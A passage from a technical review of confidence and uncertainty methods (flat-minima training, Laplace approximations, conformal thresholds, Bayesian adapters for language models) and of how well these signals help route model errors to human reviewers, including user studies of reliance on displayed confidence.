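The CIFAR-10 result is the most convincing because AUROC rose by about 0.04 while accuracy hardly changed. In the last network, calibration and ranking again changed separately. SWA left ECE at 7.10% but raised AUROC by 0.012, whereas SAM lowered ECE to 5.23% and barely affected AUROC.

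Zhu and colleagues also compared these methods with correctness ranking loss, which trains a network to be more confident on examples it has classified correctly more often during training. The combination of SAM and SWA beat the ranking loss in all three settings in the table. SAM alone did slightly worse than the ranking loss on CIFAR-100, where the ranking loss reached an AUROC of 0.866 with ResNet-110 and 0.890 with the wide network.

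Their figures also show how much a reviewer would gain. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that the model answers 95% of the cases it gets right. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, 65.7% of the errors also pass under ordinary training, compared with 61.5% for the combination. Out of 1,000 images, the ordinary network would answer about 872 and get 175 wrong, a selective risk of 20.1%. The combination would answer about 868 and get 150 wrong, a selective risk of 17.3%. About two thirds of that improvement comes from higher accuracy and the rest from better ranking.

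In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the combination beat a deep ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.936 against 0.922. But Zhu and colleagues took the ensemble's result from another paper, so the training may have differed. They also tested datasets in which some classes have 100 times as many training images as others, as happens when a disease is rare. On the imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with one standard correction for the imbalance, the combination raised AUROC from 0.845 to 0.862 and accuracy by nearly 3 points.

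These results don't establish that flatness caused the better ranking, since Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM can make a network sharper. SWA may work partly because averaging removes noise from the weights, as an ensemble does with outputs. Zhu and colleagues also found that in ordinary training, AUROC fell near the end while accuracy was still rising. SAM and SWA largely prevented that decline, so part of their advantage may come from preventing overfitting late in training.

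### Later tests and a missing comparison

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure selective risk for SAM or weight averaging. The most relevant, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), mixes CIFAR-100 test images with images of unfamiliar classes and counts any answer on an unfamiliar image as an error. The "near" set of unfamiliar images contains similar photographs, and the "far" set contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

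None of the training recipes tests SAM by itself, but two that use a variant of mixup differ mainly in whether they add SAM and SWA. Adding them raised accuracy from 79.4% to 80.7%. With softmax confidence as the score, AURC rose from 0.184 to 0.187 on the near set and fell from 0.399 to 0.352 on the far set. Later replacing SAM with a refined version made a small difference in each direction. Stronger distortions of the training images helped more, lowering AURC from 0.182 to 0.173 on the near set and from 0.368 to 0.314 on the far set.

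No comparable 2025 or 2026 study of selective risk for Laplace methods appears to exist. Researchers could usefully compare ordinary SGD, SAM and SWA by training the same kind of network with each, adding a Laplace approximation, and measuring the errors that remain at 80% or 90% coverage. They should also include an ensemble of two SGD networks, which takes about as much computation to train as one SAM network. They would fit temperatures and set thresholds on clean data, then leave both unchanged for the tests on altered data.

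### What training curvature can miss

A network's sharpness depends on its weights and its training examples, so it stays the same when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the network's error rate doubles. The Laplace variance can change, because it also depends on the new input.

A change in the data can also go unnoticed. If blur gives a truck the same last-layer features as a typical ship, a last-layer Laplace approximation assigns the truck the same low variance as the ship. If doctors change the definition of a disease, the model still gives the same scan the same answer, confidence and variance, although the right answer is now different, and only new labels could reveal the error.

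Scores related to curvature can help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests one on image collections that differ from the training data and reports competitive average results, though not the best on every collection. But such a score may not help find errors on familiar classes, because misclassified images tend to lie between two classes, while unfamiliar images can lie far from all classes. In the journal study by Zhu and colleagues, the energy score, a popular detector of unfamiliar inputs computed from the logits, lowered the AUROC for finding errors on CIFAR-100 from 0.849 to 0.768.

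The same study gives mixed evidence on whether flat-minima training helps detect unfamiliar images. When softmax confidence was the score, combining SAM and SWA improved detection for all three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Of the three trained on CIFAR-100, one improved and two got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.768 to 0.713 in the worst case.

### Thresholds after a shift

Tan and colleagues showed that SAM networks keep a lower ECE on corrupted images, and Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage in ranking errors also persists. Zhu and colleagues tested networks trained on clean images against 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, average AUROC fell from 0.901 on clean images to 0.799 on corrupted ones under ordinary training, and from 0.941 to 0.852 with SAM and SWA together. On corrupted images, the combination ranked errors better than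 ordinary training did, but less well than ordinary training did on clean images.

These figures don't show what happens to a threshold chosen before the shift. Xia and colleagues provide useful evidence on this, because they applied the same threshold for each network to 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. They set each threshold so that the network answered 10% of the combined set. The coverage figures below follow from their counts.

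| Training | Photographs answered | Error rate on those | Sketches answered | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 19.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.1$ | 18.6% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 17.8% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.2$ | 17.0% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 24.1% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.3$ | 16.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 27.4% |

After the shift to sketches, the ordinary network's confidence fell enough that the threshold sent nearly 98% of the sketches to review. But its selective risk on the sketches it still answered was about five times as high as on photographs, and for the smoothed networks the risk was around seven or eight times as high. A clinic using this threshold would therefore face a much longer review queue after a shift, and a higher error rate among the cases not sent to review.

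Li and colleagues set thresholds on one mixture of data and tested them on another. They chose a confidence threshold of 0.952 on familiar images mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs, then replaced the photographs with handwritten digits. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if most answers are right and the model also answers most of the familiar images correctly. F1 was 0.315 on the original mixture and 0.244 on the new one. The best threshold for the new mixture would have been 0.766, with an F1 of 0.272. Adding a second score designed for unfamiliar images raised F1 on the new mixture by only 0.016, to 0.260, with the old thresholds, but by 0.047, to 0.319, with the best new ones.

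Neither test compares SAM with ordinary training or includes a Laplace score, so it is still unclear whether a geometric method would keep selective risk closer to its original level after a data shift.

### Conformal prediction and certified thresholds

Conformal prediction offers something that no curvature measure does, a guarantee that holds however poor the underlying score is. In its usual form it returns a set of possible answers. An engineer computes a score on held-out cases for how badly the correct label fits the model's output. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the engineer takes the 90th smallest score and, for a new case, returns every label that scores no higher. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its correct label has a 90% chance of being in the set. (Writers on conformal prediction also call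 this probability "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of cases a model answers.)

This guarantee doesn't directly limit selective risk. Suppose a model returns a single label for 800 of 1,000 cases and every possible label for the other 200. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses in the 1,000 cases. The full sets always contain the right answer, so the misses could all fall among the 800 single labels, for an error rate of 12.5%.

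*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses selective risk itself. It looks for a threshold $\theta$ such that

$$P(\text{answer is wrong}\mid\text{confidence}>\theta)\le\alpha.$$

Selective risk can go up or down as the threshold falls, as it does in the ten-case table. The paper therefore bases its guarantee on stability, which is how little the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration case.

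A simpler approach tests a fixed list of thresholds. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and used up to 1,000 other labelled images for calibration, calculating an upper confidence bound on the error rate above each threshold. With 95% confidence, the bounds hold simultaneously for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of calibration images. Even with no errors among the calibration images it accepts, a threshold must accept at least 171 of them before its bound falls below 5%, compared with 59 for a single threshold fixed in advance.

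A better score lets the model answer more cases under such a bound. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% limit, using softmax entropy as the score let the network answer 84.8% of test images, with an actual error rate of 2.1%. Gogulapati tried adding a measure of how far an image's features lie from those typical of the predicted class. This lowered AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881 and the share of images answered to 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on the combined score met the 5% limit. The experiment covers one network and one training run. The added measure was not based on curvature, but a Laplace score could be tested the same way.

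Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* was tested only on clean images, and Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not extend to shifted data. The results on photographs and sketches show how badly it could fail there. The ordinary network made 94 errors on the 7,940 photographs it answered. For a threshold fixed in advance, that gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.4% on the error rate, yet at the same threshold the network got 6.4% of the sketches it answered wrong. To certify a threshold for sketches at 5%, an engineer would need labels for at least 59 sketches that the model answers. The new threshold would have to be stricter than the old one, because the old one's error rate on sketches is too high. Even at the old threshold, the model would have to process about 2,600 sketches to answer 59.

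## Evidence from language models

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. Researchers can make a language model do the same by asking it a multiple-choice question and treating its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D as a softmax over four classes. The algebra linking confidence to curvature then applies unchanged. The main tests of curvature-based confidence in language models use this format.

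The image results carry over best to fine-tuning, in which engineers adapt an existing model to a task with a fairly small set of examples. Winogrande-small, a common test of everyday reasoning, has 640 training examples. A run of 5,000 steps with four examples each goes through them about 31 times, so the model can assign nearly 100% probability to every training answer, as an image network does. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so its training loss stays well above zero and its outputs don't saturate in the same way.

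### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but that number depends on wording and length. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It is Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.2. The model therefore gives a total probability of 0.9 to these three versions of the same answer, but only 0.4 to the most likely wording. Length also lowers this probability, since 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36.

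Agreement among sampled answers avoids some of this. An engineer asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often each answer appears. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, summarize the counts by their entropy:

$$H_{\text{ans}}=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and a split of 7, 2 and 1 has an entropy of 0.80. For numbers and multiple-choice letters, exact matching is enough. For free text, Liu and colleagues use a second model to group answers with the same meaning, and mistakes in the grouping become mistakes in the confidence score.

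The model can also state a percentage, such as "90% sure". It generates that number the way it generates any other text, and ordinary training doesn't force the number to match the token probabilities or the agreement among samples.

Language models are trained on a cross-entropy loss over tokens, so the curvature of that loss is most closely related to token probability. But the loss averages over every token in the training text, and many tokens reflect choices of wording that don't affect whether an answer is right. Sharpness is therefore a less direct guide to a language model's errors than to a classifier's.

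### How post-training changes calibration

Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. If one continuation follows a passage 60% of the time and another 40%, the cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which companies use afterward to improve a model's answers, can remove this incentive. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two candidate answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. If it picks the first with probability $q$, its average reward is

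$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q.$$

The reward is highest at $q=1$, so training pushes the token probability toward 1 and the sampled answers toward complete agreement, even though the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Many training methods limit this effect by penalizing moves too far from the original model.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model's expected calibration error was 0.7% after pretraining and 7.4% after reinforcement learning.

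Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves newer open models overconfident. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions. Test ECE ranged from 7% to 17%. They then tested the version trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, on college chemistry and physics. ECE rose from 10% to 32% in chemistry and 38% in physics, and accuracy fell from 88% to 46% and 42%.

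Fine-tuning seems to harm calibration less in larger models. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on OpenBookQA and found that the larger ones were both more accurate and better calibrated after ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can still make a model's probabilities much worse. In one of their examples, it raised accuracy on Winogrande-small from 51% to 76% but also raised the test cross-entropy from 1.66 to 2.61. Giving both possible answers a probability of 0.5 would result in a cross-entropy of 0.69.

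### Laplace approximations on adapters

The Laplace approximation needs the curvature of the loss in every direction, which is out of reach for billions of weights. Yang and colleagues made it practical by applying it only to a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights that engineers train while the original model stays fixed. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapter adds a product of two thin matrices:

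$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 66,000. The adapters for Llama-2-7B, the model the researchers used, had about 6 million weights in total.

The Hessian for even 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues used a Kronecker-factored approximation for each layer. They built it from the Fisher information, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for a softmax classifier. One of the two factors was still about as large as the original weight matrix, so they stored a low-rank version of it. A diagonal approximation gave no consistent improvement. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same Kronecker-factored approach in work on language models that don't have to generate text from left to right.

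In the first results, the ordinary model was right 67% of the time on Winogrande-small, with an average confidence of nearly 99%. The Laplace approximation cut its expected calibration error on the test set from 31.2% to 2.1% without changing its accuracy, while averaging three separately trained adapters only lowered the error to 24.7%. This experiment used no held-out data for calibration, since the strength of the Laplace prior can be set using the training set.

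The advantage was much smaller when Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and also tried temperature scaling. The table gives test ECE.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 30.8% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
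| Winogrande-medium | 24.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| BoolQ | 7.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Temperature scaling achieved at least three quarters of the full Laplace method's improvement on four tasks, and it did better on ARC-Challenge. Test cross-entropies were even closer, with Laplace ahead by 0.01 to 0.05. Cross-entropy also improves when a model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so such small differences make a large gain in ranking quality unlikely.

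Laplace also had only a small advantage on unfamiliar questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models trained on OpenBookQA and tested on computer science, engineering, law and health. Average ECE across the four subjects was 35.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 18.2% with temperature scaling and 17.2% with Laplace. A rule such as "defer below 0.8" would be unsafe with any of these methods. Laplace did better on school science questions, which are closer to the training data, with ECEs of 5.5% and 3.1% against 9.4% and 6.3% for temperature scaling.

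*Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) directly tests abstention, though with BERT, a much older and smaller model. It applies a diagonal Laplace approximation to the model's final layer and plots accuracy against coverage on commonsense questions. At the same coverage, accuracy was slightly higher with the approximation than without it, and the paper calls the effect modest.

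Adapters also have the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues described for ReLU networks. Multiplying $A$ by 10 and dividing $B$ by 10 doesn't change $BA$ or any output, but it can change the confidence after a Laplace approximation. Adapters trained with the same recipe probably have a similar balance between $A$ and $B$, so comparisons among them are safer than comparisons across recipes.

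Fitting the approximation takes little extra memory or time, but using it to answer questions takes much more, so reports that measured different stages appear to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that fitting added only 1% to 5% to memory use during fine-tuning and would add about 1% to the time. Samplawski and colleagues measured the answering stage and found that memory demands were extreme and grew quickly with model size. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method has to compute gradients through the model for every new question, which ordinary use of a language model doesn't require. Lin and colleagues measured answering times 4.4 times as long as the ordinary model's, or 1.9 times with the last-layer version.

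### Successors that learn the spread of weights

Most of the newer methods drop the Hessian and learn how much each weight can vary during fine-tuning. BLoB, a widely used example from 2024, gives every entry of $A$ a mean and a variance. Curvature still affects the result. Near a minimum, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in a weight with curvature $h$ raises the summed training loss by about $\tfrac12h\sigma^2$. The training objective adds a penalty for departing from a prior with precision $\lambda$, so the part that depends on $\sigma^2$ is

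$$\tfrac12h\sigma^2+\tfrac12\bigl(\lambda\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2\bigr),$$

which is lowest at $\sigma^2=1/(h+\lambda)$. That is the variance a diagonal Laplace approximation would assign, but gradient descent finds it without anyone computing $h$.

Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) starts from a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount of random noise that keeps accuracy within a set tolerance. In effect, this measures how flat the loss landscape is around the adapter. TFB then adds that much noise to generate different answers. Zhang and colleagues' DALorRA treats the adapter as a sum of eight components and learns how often to switch each one off. The next table gives both methods' test ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two rows use models trained on OpenBookQA.

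| Task | Ordinary | Ensemble | Laplace | BLoB | DALorRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 17.0% | 14.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4% | 13.5% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Winogrande-medium | 13.8% | 11.2% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| BoolQ | 8.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| College chemistry | 32.5% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 14.6% |
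| College physics | 38.4% | 26.8% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 15.5% |

On the first six tasks, DALorRA's accuracy was within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. Laplace was competitive on several tasks, but its test cross-entropy on ARC-Easy was 1.04, more than twice that of ordinary fine-tuning, although its accuracy was similar and its ECE was lower. This suggests a problem with how the Laplace baseline was run.

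The table omits temperature scaling, the most important comparison. Samplawski and colleagues compared it with BLoB and TFB on OpenBookQA and found it competitive with both at every model size. They argue that many of the standard tasks are poor tests because the models can already do them. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When they varied the amount of training data on Winogrande, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated with few examples, but all the methods converged as the data grew. They advise anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier to collect validation data and fit a temperature.

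They found a clearer benefit in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Starting with ten labelled examples, they repeatedly trained a model to match graphs with equations and added the ten examples it was most uncertain about. The Bayesian methods reached a lower test cross-entropy than the single-model methods, except for Laplace, which did worse, perhaps because so few examples give a poor estimate of the Hessian. Active learning is closer than an ECE comparison to choosing cases for review. But the most informative examples to label are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, and the Bayesian methods may have done better partly because they train better on small datasets.

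The Laplace approximation's best results against temperature scaling come from larger models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two models on competition mathematics and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' written reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 12.2% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% | 5.8% |
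| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 9.0% | 8.9% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6.3% |

Accuracy on the final answers was about 50% for the first model and 62% for the second, and Laplace left it unchanged. Better-calibrated reasoning steps may not make wrong final answers easier to spot. With Llama-2-7B, Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than Laplace on only two of the six tasks. Bayesian-LoRA also used label smoothing, which can lower confidence without any Bayesian method. Lin and colleagues expect better calibration to improve selective prediction, but Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing made image classifiers worse at it.

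These methods save time in training but take longer to answer. DALorRA adds only 520 trainable parameters and took 60% to 72% of the ordinary training time, but averaging ten random versions of the adapter made evaluation take six to eight times as long. BLoB took about ten times as long as the ordinary model. Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA with four versions takes 2.8 times as long.

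### Flatness-seeking training and Muon

Researchers have also adapted SAM to language models. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) aims to make it efficient for fine-tuning large models, and *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) aims to improve performance on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM to a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Success at these goals would not establish better calibration. In image networks, SAM's calibration benefit depended on the radius, and temperature scaling often removed most of it.

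When a language model is fine-tuned for many passes on a few hundred examples, SAM should keep the training probabilities further from 1, as it did in image networks. But an adapter restricts the directions in which SAM can move the weights, and the loss can be flat in those directions and sharp in others. An engineer could test the benefit by training one adapter with SAM and one without, fitting a temperature to each, and comparing how well their confidence separates correct answers from errors.

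Moonshot AI used a version of the optimizer Muon to pretrain Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, in 2025, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5. Morosini and colleagues describe severe overconfidence on test data in networks trained with Muon, but these were small image networks, so the result is weak evidence about such large models. Their main network also trained repeatedly on the same 5,000 images, while pretraining mostly uses fresh text. Carrell and colleagues found that training on fresh examples kept an image network fairly well calibrated.

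Comparing Kimi K2 with a model trained with AdamW would not show whether the optimizer affects calibration, because the two models would also differ in data and post-training. A useful test would be to train the same language model with each optimizer to the same loss on new text, then measure calibration before and after identical post-training.

### Measuring sharpness in large models

Standard methods estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, sometimes hundreds of times. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain that common attention routines, which make large models fast, don't support the second round of differentiation these products need. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) gets around this by switching to a plainer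 attention routine for the measurement. Most earlier studies kept to models of around 10 million weights.

Kalra and colleagues use a cheaper measure, critical sharpness. They take the direction $\Delta\theta$ of the next training update and find the smallest step size $\eta_c$ at which the loss rises instead of falling. Critical sharpness is then

$$\lambda_c=\frac{2}{\eta_c}.$$

If the loss starts to rise at a step size of 0.004, the critical sharpness is 500. To find this step size, $\eta_c$, researchers double or halve the step until the loss crosses its starting value, then narrow the range by bisection. This usually takes five or six runs of the model on a batch of data and requires no second derivatives.

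For plain gradient descent on a roughly quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length along its eigenvector. Suppose 90% of the squared length lies in a direction with curvature 10 and the rest in one with curvature 100. Critical sharpness is then 19, although the largest eigenvalue is 100. It can therefore miss a high-curvature direction along which the update barely moves.

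Kalra and colleagues applied the measure to saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model's sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the next training stage as the learning rate declined. This matches the edge-of-stability results in small networks, so a language model's sharpness is also hard to interpret without knowing its learning-rate schedule.

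They used a related measure to choose training data that would improve the model's mathematics without losing its other abilities. The measure indicated a mixture with about 70% of the original kind of data, close to the 60% that worked best in their tests. An engineer chooses the mixture once per training run, whereas the choice of whether to defer arises with every question.

Another shortcut is to perturb the weights and measure how much the loss changes. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses such a measure for models with billions of weights. The paper checked the measure on a model with 14 million weights, where it closely tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue through pretraining. This supports the shortcut, but the model in the check was far smaller than those the shortcut is meant for.

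### Adding noise to find wrong answers

Noise is more useful for oversight when an engineer checks how it changes a particular answer. Liu and colleagues add random noise to the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They show that this has the same effect as changing some of the weights (the constant terms in certain layers). They sample ten answers, drawing new noise for each and keeping it fixed while the model writes, and then compute the entropy of the ten answers. If a small disturbance often changes the answer, the question moves up the review queue.

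This method needs no Hessian or training data, though Liu and colleagues use labelled questions to choose the amount of noise. Like the gradient-length score for image classifiers, it does not measure curvature. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers, without and with noise.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
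| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Both columns use ten samples, so extra computation does not explain the benefit of noise. Noise helps more in mathematics, perhaps because its effect accumulates over many reasoning steps. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights had an accuracy of about 24% in mathematics with or without noise. These models are far weaker than current ones, which rarely fail at grade-school mathematics, and noise may be less likely to change the wrong answers that current models still give.

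The choice of score can matter as much as the noise. On trivia questions with Llama 2, entropy computed from token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.793 without noise, while semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached 0.772 even with noise.

### Cheaper rivals and who can use them

Sampling agreement needs only the model's text, so anyone who can ask a question several times can compute it. Its main weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and reinforcement learning may make this more common. Some disturbances can also be applied without access to the weights. Liu and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in Llama 3.2's prompt. On trivia, shuffling raised AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783, nearly as much as noise did (0.785). On commonsense questions, the gain was about two thirds of that from noise, but shuffling didn't help in mathematics.

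Zhang and colleagues generated trivia answers from several random versions of each adapter and used agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. AUROC was 0.821 for DALorRA, 0.819 for BLoB and 0.807 for TFB. They did not compare these with repeated sampling from an ordinary adapter, so it is unclear how much changing the weights helps.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Training it requires labelled answers, but using it takes only one run of the model per question, which is much less compute than drawing ten samples. Liu and colleagues caution that detectors trained in this way can perform worse when the new questions differ from the training questions. An advantage of probes over curvature scores is that they are trained directly to predict correctness.

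Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately, for example by subtracting a squared-error penalty, as in the Brier score, from the reward. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so the accurate statement gets a higher average reward. Such training can improve calibration, but good ranking still depends on how well the model distinguishes its easy questions from its hard ones.

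| Signal | Access needed | Work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Weights, or probabilities from the provider | Almost none |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text only | About ten answers |
| Probe | Activations and labelled answers | Very little |
| Trained confidence statement | Ability to train the model, and labelled answers | A few more tokens |
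| Noise in activations | Ability to change activations | About ten answers |
| Laplace on an adapter | Weights and fine-tuning data | Gradients through the model |
| Sharpness of the whole model | Weights and training data | None, but the value is the same for every question |

A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own computers can use every row except perhaps the last, since the developers of many open models don't release their training data. A hospital that rents a closed model usually cannot compute a curvature score, even if the provider lets it fine-tune the model, because the adapter stays on the provider's computers. The provider could compute the score and send it with each answer. The hospital could then check it against its own labelled cases, as it could with agreement or a stated percentage, without knowing how the provider produced it.

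## Studies of people who act on a confidence signal

A score that ranks a model's errors well can still fail to reduce them, because a person has to act on it. With a fixed threshold or a fixed number of reviews, software decides which cases the person sees. In many workplaces, though, the person sees the model's answer to every case, perhaps with a confidence figure, and decides whether to accept the answer. Experiments show that people respond strongly to displayed confidence, which helps or misleads them depending on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

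### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, given facts such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone. The other four also saw the answers of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Of these four groups, one saw nothing else, another was told that the model was right 80% of the time, and a third saw the model's confidence in each answer.

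The last group of participants saw the forest model's accuracy on similar people. The researchers trained a separate decision tree to predict the forest's errors, and counted people as similar if the tree put them in the same group.

The table compares the odds of following the model's advice with those in the group that saw only its answers.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, low confidence | Odds of following wrong advice, high confidence |
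|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the overall accuracy did not significantly improve decisions. Showing confidence or similar-case accuracy did, compared with working alone. Compared with seeing only the answer, the gain was 3.5 percentage points for confidence and 2.5 for similar-case accuracy. With about 55 people per group, the standard error of each gain is roughly 1.7 points, so the gain from similar-case accuracy could easily be due to chance.

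The improvement came mainly from participants accepting more of the model's right answers. Neither display significantly changed how often they followed wrong advice overall. Participants rejected more of the mistakes shown with low confidence but accepted more of those shown with high confidence.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney, Behzad and two others, 2026) draws lessons from this experiment for doctors. The original results don't support its abstract's claim that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow its confident mistakes than people who saw only its answer. They were somewhat less likely to do so than people who saw its confidence, but that difference was not significant.

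The experiment could hardly have shown such a benefit, because similar-case accuracy can expose a confident mistake only when it disagrees with the model's confidence. Behzad and colleagues chose the 40 cases so that both figures always fell on the same side of 80%. Whenever the model was confidently wrong, similar-case accuracy was therefore misleadingly high too.

### Explanations and stated probabilities

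*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations. In the study, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles by trying to find the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty students worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. Some of these groups also saw extra information, such as a language model's explanation or the AI's probability for each possible answer.

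Each group of students encountered 80 wrong AI answers in total. Students with explanations caught 13 (16.2%), meaning that they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. Students with probabilities caught 30 (37.5%). The differences across the four AI groups were not statistically significant (p = .055).

The two groups also differed in more than the form of support. The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. The groups therefore saw different models' mistakes, on items that the researchers had selected separately. DCNet's probabilities were raw softmax outputs, without temperature scaling.

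Overall accuracy was 24.6% for students working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% for those with AI support, with no significant differences among the AI groups. The probability group did best, at 60.5%, but the AI's own accuracy was 60%. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities differed by more than 10 points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This suggests that the students didn't fully use the information in the probabilities, though the calculation reuses the same 20 people's answers to ten selected puzzles.

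Explanations worked better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, again saw an AI that was right six times out of ten.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Errors caught |
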